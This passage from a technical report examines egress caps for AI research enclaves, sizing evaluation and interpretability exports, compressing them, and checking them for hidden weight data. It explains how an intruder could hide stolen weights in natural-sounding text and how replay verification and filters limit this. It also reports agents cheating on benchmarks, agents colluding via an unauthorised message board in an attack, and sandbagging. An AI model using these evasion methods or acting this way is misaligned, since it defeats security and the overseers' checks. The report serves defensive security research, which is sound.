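| All weights at 1 bit | 125 GB | 2 years | Demonstrated only on small models |
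| Half the weights removed, the rest at 1 bit | about 62 GB | 1 year | Assumed |

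## How much data evaluation and interpretability research needs to take out

If an enclave's outbound line is slow enough that a 125 GB payload would take two years to send, all its researchers together can export about 170 MB a day. Test scores use almost none of this, and a large set of written answers uses about half of one day's allowance. Activations are far larger, and for a text the length of a novel they can take up as much space as the model's weights.

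### Scores, answers and log-probabilities

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 10,000 questions and each answer is 2,000 tokens long. The answers total 20 million tokens, or about 80 MB of plain text at four bytes per token. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the evaluator wants to keep it, the total grows to 480 MB. Pass-or-fail scores take only one bit per question, so all 10,000 fit in 1.25 KB.

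Log-probabilities can take up far more space than the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model calculates 100,000 log-probabilities at every step. At 16 bits each, they take up 200 KB per token, or 4 TB for the 20 million tokens. That is twice the size of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. But an evaluator who wants to know how likely the model was to give the correct answers needs only one number per question, or 20 KB in all.

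### Agent transcripts

An AI agent's transcript records the messages, commands and results from each of the many steps in a task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per run, and would take up about 10 GB as plain text, or 8 per cent of the 125 GB payload. There may be much less distinct text, because agents usually resend the earlier conversation to the model at each step.

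The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs across 54 models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses only the pass or fail result of each run to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the benchmark and the software that turns the model into an agent. Those results fit into 3.7 KB. Adding model and task names would bring a usable table to perhaps 1 or 2 MB.

Smaller studies also produce a lot of text. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 words, they would take up about 380 MB in total.

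Evaluators want the transcripts because a score doesn't show how an agent got it. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the logs of four benchmarks. They found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and others that paid for flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one agent's software had leaked test data, which invalidated its results. An evaluator could run the same search inside an enclave and export a few pages of findings.

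An investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for needs to read more widely. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. If these transcripts were as long as the average in the leaderboard logs, they came to about 600 MB. METR found from this material that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Investigators can read such material on site, so they may need to see hundreds of times as much data as they need to export.

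### What evaluators need to keep

If only a score leaves the enclave, outsiders cannot check how the evaluator calculated it, and the same answers can produce very different scores. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes an older Meta model that scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam with one team's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's. The paper also reports its own tests, which kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rules. Under a stricter definition of a pass, the pass rate on one benchmark fell from 34.2 to 13.3 per cent.

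Masters and colleagues also inspected 50 popular software projects for training and evaluation, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. An evaluator can add that number with a few extra bytes, but a later researcher may ask a question that nobody anticipated. When Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of a safety benchmark, they found that 20.6 per cent of the responses it had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. A researcher with only the published scores would have had to run the agents again to discover this.

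An enclave can preserve much of this value if the developer keeps the transcripts inside and lets later researchers submit new code to analyse them. The evaluator can export a hash of the stored files with the results, so outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the files. Masters and colleagues propose publishing the scoring rules and a list of what each score leaves out, and they allow for cases where the full record has to stay private. The rules and list would take up kilobytes. Outsiders would still depend on the developer, who could delete the transcripts or refuse access to them.

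Evaluators mostly ask for access to a model and time to use it, which requires few exports. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, from black-box access to access that includes activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Even at the lowest level, evaluators sometimes see the model's reasoning, which can help them tell whether it failed a task or refused it.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have continued access to the same version of a model, so that others can repeat the tests. They point out that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time might prefer to take raw data away and analyse it later. A longer stay or continued remote access would give evaluators less reason to do this.

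Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a nondisclosure agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, and the public would receive a redacted version. A 50,000-word report is only about 300 KB as plain text, so it would fit within the volume limit.

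METR (2025) published a dataset of transcripts to help researchers test systems that monitor agents, but warned that some *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, probably cannot be detected from transcripts. Researchers who look for it inside the model have to work with much more data.

### Activations

Many interpretability experiments record a model's activations layer by layer. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at 16 bits each, one token produces

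80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.31 MB

The token takes about four bytes as text, so its activations are more than 300,000 times as large. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. If it has these dimensions, its activations reach the same size after about 107,000 tokens, or 80,000 words.

A thief would compress the weights, so even fewer activations would match them in size. At one bit per parameter, the same model would take up 8.75 GB. Its activations reach that size after 6,700 tokens, about the length of one 5,000-word research report. Although the activations are not a copy of the weights, a cap high enough to let that much activation data out would also let out the compressed weights.

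Researchers seldom need every layer and every token. In the earlier example of true and false statements, the researcher might record one layer's activations at the last token of each of the 10,000 statements. These take up 164 MB, nearly a full day's allowance. Activations from all 80 layers would take up 13 GB. The researcher then trains a classifier, called a *probe*, on one layer's activations. The probe has one weight for each of the 8,192 numbers recorded per statement and takes up 16 KB.

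Researchers often export the activations anyway because it is convenient. lmprobe, a small tool for training probes, can fetch activations from a remote service and store them on the researcher's own computer, so the researcher can rerun the probe without another remote call. This is sensible when the model is public and bandwidth is cheap, but in an enclave both the stored activations and the training would have to stay inside.

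### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that splits each activation into a small number of features, which researchers hope correspond to recognisable concepts. One matrix calculates how strongly each feature is present, and another rebuilds the activation from the features. If the autoencoder has 131,072 features and the activation has 8,192 numbers, the two matrices take up

2 × 131,072 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 4.3 GB

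An autoencoder for each of the 80 layers would bring the total to 344 GB, about two and a half times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires far more data than the finished autoencoder contains. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them on three open Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million GB) of activations. That is roughly 300,000 times the size of the three models' weights at 16 bits per parameter. For a single location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations for 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes (110 TB) at 32 bits per number.

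Lieberum and colleagues stored all these activations because it was cheaper than running the models again for each new autoencoder. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. To train one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model without waiting for data, they had to read more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk. That is over half a million times the speed of the 16-kilobit-per-second line, so the autoencoders have to be trained where the activations are stored.

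The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters would take up over 2 TB, more than 20 times as much as the weights of the five models combined.

Google DeepMind could publish these tools freely because anyone can already download the Gemma weights. For a protected model, the autoencoders would have to stay inside the enclave, where researchers could still use them. An outsider would have little use for one without activations from the same model. Researchers could instead export descriptions of the features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain a feature, then tested whether the explanation predicted which passages would activate it. At 30 words each,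 explanations for all 131,072 features would take about 24 MB.

Studies that test existing autoencoders need much less data than studies that train new ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50,000 activations for calibration and up to 100,000 more for evaluation. If each activation consists of 8,192 16-bit numbers, 150,000 activations would take up 2.5 GB. The results are mostly tables of error rates, so only a few kilobytes would have to leave the environment.

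Demand for new sparse autoencoders may also fall. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team behind both collections has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, but still expects the released ones to be useful for studying real problems in models. That work mostly requires running the released autoencoders.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* maps how features in different layers contributed to one output. Researchers collect the features that were active for a given prompt, then remove those that made little difference to the output. If 1,000 features and 50,000 connections remain, and each connection takes 8 bytes, the graph is about 400 KB. A researcher could export more than 400 such graphs a day over the slow line.

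The tool that produces the graph can be much larger than the model it is used to study. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the computation inside a layer. A *cross-layer transcoder* also connects each feature to the layers that follow, so its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. A cross-layer transcoder with 131,072 features in each of 80 layers would take up about 7 TB, some 50 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model.

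McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders gave graphs with fewer features and connections than single-layer transcoders did. A larger tool inside the enclave can therefore reduce how much data researchers need to take out.

### Services that run research code beside the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already lets researchers study large models without downloading the weights or most of the activations. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes it as a shared service developed by Northeastern University with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. People with a US affiliation or collaborator can use it free for research and teaching.

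Researchers write their experiments in Python with the NNsight library. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain that the library turns this code into a graph of operations and sends it to the server. The server carries out those operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked to be saved.

In *activation patching*, a common experiment, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. With Petals, an older service, the researcher had to download the activations, change them and send them back. NDIF makes the change on the server and returns only the measurement, so much less data has to leave. Testing every layer of an 80-layer model on 32 prompts, with one 16-bit number saved per test, produces about 5 KB of results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much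 faster than Petals for such experiments, so researchers have a reason to work this way even without an egress cap.

NDIF's design does not protect the weights by itself, because a researcher can ask the server to save far more than a few numbers. NDIF gives users a copy of the model's parameters so that one person's experiment cannot alter the model for everyone else. The models on the service are open, so their weights do not need to be kept secret.

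*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed limiting outgoing bandwidth so that companies could offer closed models through NDIF. Bau, who works on NDIF, argued that users could do the full range of legitimate research with minimal downloads, and that a thief would then need the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years to steal a model's weights.

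A European trial gives some idea of how close current practice is to that goal. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) set up a similar service in Germany and gave 16 researchers access for about six weeks. Participants complained that downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes, and asked for compressed outputs and a way to run several analysis steps in one request. The service also had no built-in support for remotely training tools such as sparse autoencoders, which sometimes delayed their work.

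Researchers exported large files, but meeting several of their requests would reduce the need to do so. The two most popular methods were activation patching and the *logit lens*, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Both can produce small results. For one token, the logit lens's five most likely predictions at each of 80 layers take up about 2.4 KB.

On the busiest day, the service received more than 700 requests. If that many requests shared the 16-kilobit line equally, each could return about 240 KB. That is enough for a chart or a table of patching results, but it would hold one layer's activations for only about 15 tokens. Heithoff and colleagues note that few participants gave feedback, so the trial is weak evidence of what researchers in general need. The models were also public, so participants had no security reason to limit their downloads.

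Some research services already limit the size of the results they return. Globus Compute, which runs functions on remote computers for scientists, allows 10 MB per result. Globus warns that results above the limit are lost and advises users to save large results to disk and transfer them separately. A 10 MB result could hold 600 probes, or the complete activations of only seven tokens.

An enclave would also have to count those separate transfers and limit the total amount of data leaving, since 12,500 results of 10 MB each add up to 125 GB.

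### Fine-tuned adapters

If evaluators fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model using LoRA, the thin factors described earlier take up about 550 MB. The factors are useless without the original weights, so nobody outside could use them to repeat the test. Evaluators can leave the factors in the enclave for later checks and export the scores, the training settings and, if necessary, the training examples.

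### Which exports fit under a tight cap

The table shows how long each export would take over the 16-kilobit line if nobody else were using it. The interpretability rows are for the 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, except the last, which is for one location in Gemma 2 9B.

| Export | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass or fail for 10,000 questions | 1.25 KB | under 1 second |
| One probe | 16 KB | 8 seconds |
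| One attribution graph | 400 KB | 3 minutes |
| 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens | 80 MB | 11 hours |
| LoRA factors | 550 MB | 3 days |
| One sparse autoencoder | 4.3 GB | 25 days |
| Logs of 21,730 agent runs | 10 GB | 2 months |
| Complete activations for 107,000 tokens | 140 GB | 2 years and 3 months |
| Sparse autoencoders for all 80 layers | 344 GB | 5 years and 6 months |
| Activations used to train one sparse autoencoder | 110 TB | about 1,800 years |

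Scores, probes, graphs and written reports fit easily within a cap, even if dozens of researchers share the connection. Full answers fit if researchers choose which ones to take out. A large set of agent logs or a single sparse autoencoder would block everyone else's transfers for weeks, so it makes sense to keep both inside and analyse the logs there. No useful cap could accommodate complete activations on the scale that interpretability research uses. To do that research under a cap, researchers need enough storage and computing power inside the enclave.

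A smaller model needs a tighter cap, although its answers and transcripts may be just as long. A developer would have to limit exports to 12 MB a day to prevent a one-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model from leaving within two years. At that rate, the 80 MB of answers would take almost a week to export, and the agent logs would be larger than the one-bit copy itself.

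## Compressing and summarising results before they leave

Researchers can often send out the same findings in far fewer bytes if they analyse the raw data inside the enclave and compress whatever still has to leave. The developer can then set a lower egress cap without slowing the research.

### Exporting counts instead of answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests more often when the prompt mentions that someone is watching. The evaluator gives the model 10,000 requests on 20 topics, each once with the mention and once without. If the 20,000 answers average 500 tokens, they take up about 40 MB as plain text.

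A program inside the enclave can label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, then count the labels for each topic. This gives 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 counts. None can exceed 500, so each fits in two bytes and the whole table takes up 240 bytes.

The counts depend on the accuracy of the labels, so the evaluator might also export 50 complete answers, or about 100 KB, and label them by hand. If the program labelled all 50 correctly, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the program's error rate is below about 6 per cent. The evaluator should choose the 50 at random before the run, so that nobody inside can pick favourable ones. The export is then one four-hundredth the size of the full set of answers, and most of it is the sample.

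Researchers can shrink many interpretability results in the same way, because the code they send to NDIF can include whole training loops (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.).

Trial-and-error research may need very little feedback from each trial. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, such as recognising images and predicting text. After each attempt, an agent received either an exact score or a single bit showing whether the attempt had beaten its best so far. On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with exact scores, or slightly better. At one bit each, 50 experiments produce 50 bits of feedback. But these agents had one clear score to improve, which open-ended investigations seldom have.

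### Arithmetic coding with a shared model

Some text, like the 50 sample answers, has to leave word for word. A language model can compress it to a much smaller size if the sender and the receiver both have a copy of the model. The shared model can be a weak one that the developer doesn't mind losing, such as an open model.

At each point in the text, the model gives a probability for every possible next word. *Arithmetic coding* turns these probabilities into a short message. A word to which the model gave probability q costs

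−log₂ q bits

A word with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a nearly certain word takes almost none. The table uses invented probabilities for the sentence "The model refused to answer."

| Next word | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| model | 1/8 | 3 |
| refused | 1/64 | 6 |
| to | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| answer | 1/2 | 1 |
| full stop | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 12.2 |

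The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first word, each as wide as that word's probability. The segment for "The" is 0.25 wide. The coder then divides that segment among the possible second words, keeps the part for "model", and continues to the end of the sentence. The last segment is about 0.0002 wide, and any number inside it identifies the sentence.

The receiver runs the same model, draws the same segments and finds the one that contains the number. That segment gives the first word, which the receiver feeds to the model to draw the next segments. The formula in *Information Capacity* (2025) rounds the total up and adds one bit, so the message takes 14 bits, compared with 224 bits for the sentence as plain text.

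### How far text shrinks

The result of just under 1 bit per token in Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research came from a test by Fabien Roger. Roger trained a larger model to follow instructions, then trained a smaller one to imitate its answers and used the smaller one as the shared model. The larger model always chose its most likely token, which made its answers easier to predict than ordinary chatbot output. Greenblatt suggested also training the larger model to stay close to the smaller one's predictions wherever this doesn't make its answers worse.

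In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used Mistral-7B, an open model, as the shared model and counted uncompressed text as about 15 bits per token. The model alone reduced the text to 0.18 of that size, or 2.7 bits per token. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each of ten topics, such as code or role-play. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, the 50 sample answers would take 4.4 KB instead of 100 KB.

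Both sides need the adapters, and each adapter could take up tens of megabytes. If the developer trained them inside the enclave, sending them out would use up part of the allowance. Training them outside, on text that has already left, and sending copies in would use less of it.

Research reports will probably shrink less than chatbot answers, which are full of stock phrases. Rinberg and colleagues compressed Wikipedia articles to a ratio of only 0.148, or about 2.2 bits per token, even with adapters. At that rate, a 5,000-word report would shrink from 30 KB to about 1.8 KB. Sending it at 1.6 kilobits per second would take about nine seconds, while the uncompressed report would take 15 seconds on a line ten times as fast. Compression could therefore make up for the whole tenfold safety margin, at least for text.

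The shared model can be small. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a 135-million-parameter model with simpler predictors and shrank 100 MB of Wikipedia text to 11.7 MB, about a third the size of the output from the common program gzip. Compression is also fast enough for the 16-kilobit line. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) processed up to 181 KB of text per second on one A100 processor and shrank it to about a seventh of its original size. At that ratio, the line can carry only about 14 KB of original text per second.

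### Shorter rewrites

If the exact wording doesn't matter, a model can shorten the text before compression. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. The original solutions compressed to 0.073 of their size. One rewrite reduced this to 0.039, and choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced it to 0.034.

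Rewriting a solution to be shorter reduces its length more than its compressed size. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, a typical solution shrank from 2,100 characters to 590, but its compressed size only halved. Most of the words that a rewrite removes, such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", are easy to predict, so they take up very little space when compressed.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a method based on the game Twenty Questions. Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus, the stronger model, answers them, and Haiku revises the solution. A second copy of Haiku inside the enclave can produce the same questions, so only the ten answers have to leave, at one bit each. In one programming task, Haiku's solution compared the wrong numbers, and a single "no" was enough for Haiku to correct it.

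Of the problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had got wrong, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent with the method on five easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on three harder ones. In a control, Haiku answered its own questions, so no knowledge came from Opus.

| Benchmark | Problems | Recovered when Haiku answers | Recovered when Opus answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School mathematics | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
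| Algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate science | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (harder) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Programming (harder) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (harder) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Haiku achieved most of the improvement by checking its own work. Over all 557 problems, it recovered about 21 per cent with Opus's answers and 19 per cent with its own. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 12 problems. In 31 per cent of the successful cases, Opus had answered "yes" to every question, so it had pointed out no mistakes.

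Even the small advantage may be overstated. According to the paper's main text, Opus saw the correct answer while it responded, which would not happen in real use. An appendix contradicts this, stating that Opus relied on its own solution in the main results. The appendices also compare results with and without the correct answer on a wider set that includes problems Opus had failed. With the answer, Opus's help raised average recovery from 23.9 to 26.6 per cent. Without the answer, and with a judge that could end the exchange early, recovery rose from 21.9 to 22.0 per cent.

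Better questions might make the method more useful. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, recovery rose to 51.5 per cent in programming and 13.1 per cent on the expert questions. But the Haiku model outside the environment could not reproduce Opus's questions, so the questions would have to be sent out with the answers. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

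Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could let its most capable model send out only such answers, while a weaker model outside writes the full text for users. A lifetime budget of 125 GB would cover 100 billion exchanges of ten bits, far more than if the capable model sent full answers. The gateway would have to pack many exchanges into each message, because a 40-byte packet header alone is 320 bits. For now, users would get answers little better than the weaker model could write alone.

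### When the two copies disagree

Arithmetic coding can fail if the two copies of the shared model calculate slightly different probabilities. The receiver then draws the segments in different places and may decode the wrong word, which changes all the predictions after it. Such differences are common because processors round numbers and may add them in different orders.

Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, compressed 150 short texts on one Apple laptop and tried to decode them on another with a different chip. Ordinary arithmetic coding recovered none of them. Their method rounds the probabilities to a coarser scale and sends extra bits to settle cases near a rounding boundary. At its most tolerant setting, it recovered every text. In a separate test on Wikipedia articles, this setting raised the compressed size from 7 to 21 per cent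 of the original, compared with 35 per cent for the best conventional program.

A developer who controls both ends can instead use identical processors, software and settings. It would also be sensible to decode each file on a second machine inside the enclave before sending it, because a one-way link can't return an error message if decoding fails outside.

The yes-or-no method has the same weakness, since both copies of Haiku have to write the same questions. The weakness is easier to fix here, because the outside copy can send its questions in through the unrestricted incoming line, so that only the ten answers count as egress.

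### Evidence that has to stay verbatim

A rewrite can keep the conclusion but lose the evidence for it. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) instructed models to answer in a clipped style that omits words like "the" and "of". Among six models that don't reason at length before answering, 52 per cent of all the answers were correct but didn't match the same model's unrestricted answers. An automated judge counted two answers as matching only if each implied the other. The models wrote short answers directly rather than rewriting long ones, but a rewrite can change the meaning in the same way.

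Rinberg and colleagues checked their rewrites by removing the final answer from the solution before the model shortened it. The model then had to work out the answer from the short version. They acknowledge that the short version might hint at the answer without preserving the reasoning, and that a person might find it harder to follow.

The detail lost in a summary matters most when the exact wording is the evidence. An evaluator who suspects a model of deliberately underperforming may care about one hesitant sentence in its reasoning, and a summary could easily leave that sentence out. The evaluator should export such passages word for word, compressed with arithmetic coding, and summarise the rest.

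### Counting the bits that cross the line

Compression helps protect weights because it shrinks legitimate exports far more than it shrinks stolen weights. A thief will already have compressed the weights as far as possible, and a model that predicts English does not help compress them further.

But when a secret fits in a few sentences, compression helps the thief. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an intruder who can use the model could apply the same methods to get more confidential information out per bit. Bertran and colleagues had a model summarise, in at most 32 tokens each, the best training strategies their agents had found, and gave each summary to a fresh agent. These agents came within 5 per cent of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Even uncompressed, 32 tokens take up only about 70 bytes.

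An information budget should count the bits that leave the environment after compression, including headers. If the developer instead counted every token as 1.4 bits, the average, a thief could write nonsense out of improbable tokens that each carry up to 15 bits of stolen data, more than ten times the amount counted. If the developer counted compressed bits, the full size of the nonsense would be deducted from the budget.

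Counting results at their original size would waste the allowance. The 50 sample answers would use 100 KB of it, although the 4.4 KB that leaves can carry at most 4.4 KB of stolen data.

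## Checking that approved exports carry nothing hidden

An intruder who controls a researcher's session could hide a piece of the weights in a table of results. If the table still looked ordinary, the gateway would release it. The speed of such a theft depends on the usable fraction, the share of outgoing bits that can secretly carry stolen data.

The 16-kilobit line in the two-year example is slow enough even if the thief can use every bit, which is a usable fraction of 1. If checks held the fraction to a tenth, the same theft would take 20 years. The developer could instead run the line ten times as fast and keep the two-year guarantee, but only while the checks worked.

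### Fixed formats and rounded numbers

The simplest check is to restrict what a file can contain. For example, a form that allows one of 20 topics and one of three labels has only 60 possible combinations, so each completed form carries less than 6 bits, even if an intruder fills it in.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to forms in which AI agents explain an action before they take it. Most fields accept only fixed labels, short identifiers or hashes. One field, a short summary, is still free text, and a scan for known markers would miss data hidden there in a new way. Data could also be hidden in the hash fields because hashes look random, so the gateway should calculate the hashes itself.

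Network packets have similar fields. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for inspectors who want to confirm that a data centre runs only the work its operator has declared. The gateway sets padding to zero and overwrites header values that the sender could choose. Some of these values have to be unpredictable, so the operator and the inspector each contribute a random number and the gateway combines the two. The researchers also suggested rules on how much unverifiable data, such as chip temperature readings, may leave. They had not yet tested the design in hardware.

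Numbers often have more digits than are useful. Computers commonly store an accuracy figure in 64 bits. If a model gets about half of 10,000 questions right, the standard error (the typical variation due to chance) is 0.5 percentage points, so digits beyond the first decimal place aren't useful to the reader. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can be stored in just under 10 bits. Rounding a table of 1,000 such figures therefore cuts the space for hidden data from 8 KB to about 1.25 KB.

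The gateway has to do the rounding, since an intruder could tamper with software in the researcher's session. Rounding doesn't show whether the remaining digits are genuine. An intruder willing to spoil the results could replace all 1,000 figures with hidden data, using the whole 1.25 KB, unless someone checks the figures against the experiment.

### Filters for improbable text

A basic text filter searches for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. Rinberg and colleagues point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that such a filter is easy to evade. In 2024, Karvonen proposed a stronger filter that uses a small language model to estimate how probable the outgoing text is, then blocks or flags improbable passages. The developer could tolerate many false alarms from this filter, because even if it let through 100 MB of flagged text each day, 2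 TB of weights would take 20,000 days to leave as flagged text.

The text that passes the filter is a bigger problem, because people can express the same thought in many ways, which leaves room to hide data in natural-sounding text. Commenters on Karvonen's post argued that compressing the text with the small model would work better, since the developer could then strictly limit the remaining bits. Defenders of the filter replied that it can run before compression and works best against an attacker who controls only some of the machines.

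In the tests described earlier, chatbot answers shrank to between 1.4 and 2.7 bits per token, or 9 to 18 per cent of their uncompressed size. A filter built on the same small model could not rule out roughly that much hidden data in each token. This range is close to the usable fraction of a tenth that Brown and colleagues assumed for their theft scenario.

### Replaying a model's answers

In replay verification, a trusted machine repeats the declared computation and checks that the output matches what was sent. Language models choose their words partly at random, but the machine can reproduce the random numbers because they come from a program that always produces the same sequence if it starts from the same number, called the *seed*.

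Common software chooses a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and picking the highest total. The figures in this example are invented.

| Candidate token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| safe | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| harmless | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed gets the same totals and also picks "harmless". If the server had sent "safe", the trusted machine would show that token's total to be 0.6 lower than the total for "harmless".

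The trusted machine processes the prompt and the complete answer in one pass, which gives the scores for every position and is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer again. It scores each token based on the text that actually came before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect the comparison at later positions.

Machines that nobody has tampered with can still get different results from the same computation, because of the same rounding differences that can disrupt arithmetic coding. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of the additions depends on the processor type, the software and how many requests the server handles together.

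These tiny differences change the choice of token only when two totals are almost equal. An error of 0.01 could not close the gap of 0.6 in the example. But if the top two totals were 2.400 and 2.395, an uncompromised machine could output either token. The check has to accept both, which gives an intruder some freedom to choose between them.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on two types of Nvidia processor. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Mismatched hardware made the check less precise. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their standard score reliably detected a slight change in the sampling settings only if the trusted machine had the same type of processor and software as the server.

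### How much data could still be hidden

Rinberg and colleagues used replay to calculate an upper limit on how much data a model's answers could hide. They ran 500 real chatbot prompts through each of four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, generating up to 500 tokens per answer. At each position, they counted the tokens the check would accept. A position with only one acceptable token can't hide any data, while a position with two can hide one bit.

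On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this came to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. One token from the model's vocabulary of 151,936 can carry at most 17.2 bits, so the limit is about 0.09 bits per token. A theft would take more than 200 times as long, so the 1 TB model in the paper's example would take more than 200 days to steal instead of about a day.

The factor of 200 assumes that, without replay, the thief could use all 17 bits per token. Doing so would produce gibberish, which even a simple text filter should catch. If the thief already has to write natural-sounding text, which carries 1.4 to 2.7 bits per token, replay makes the theft take roughly 15 to 30 times as long. The thief could also avoid much of this delay by compressing the weights.

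The limit is conservative in other respects. It is calculated for a thief who knows the seed and can make full use of every acceptable token, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attacks to achieve much less. The limit also varies with the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts across six models, but only 60 to 118 times on unfavourable ones.

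For a very large service, even a small leak per token adds up. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 processors that each generate 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 bits per token, an intruder who controlled all the answers could send out 40 megabits per second and steal a 1 TB model in less than three days. A 125 GB payload would take about seven hours.

Rinberg and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, in their abstract, but 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, in their list of contributions. The lower figure is probably right, since their charts plot the rate in per cent and Cankaya and colleagues also read it as 0.01 per cent. The rate applies to single tokens. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1 per cent would flag 99 per cent of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 0.01 per cent would flag about 5 per cent.

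The trusted machine can check a random sample of answers, as long as an intruder cannot predict which ones the machine will choose. If one answer in 100 carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A research enclave exports so little that the machine could check all of it. The trusted machine also holds the weights, so it needs its own tight egress cap, which is practical because it only has to send out its verdicts.

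### Pooling evidence from many answers

A busy service could not investigate one in every 20 honest answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combined evidence across answers. Counting the answers with a mismatch would do little to detect tampering, because 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. But mismatches in honest answers mostly occurred where two totals were nearly equal, so a mismatch where the totals were far apart was much stronger evidence of tampering.

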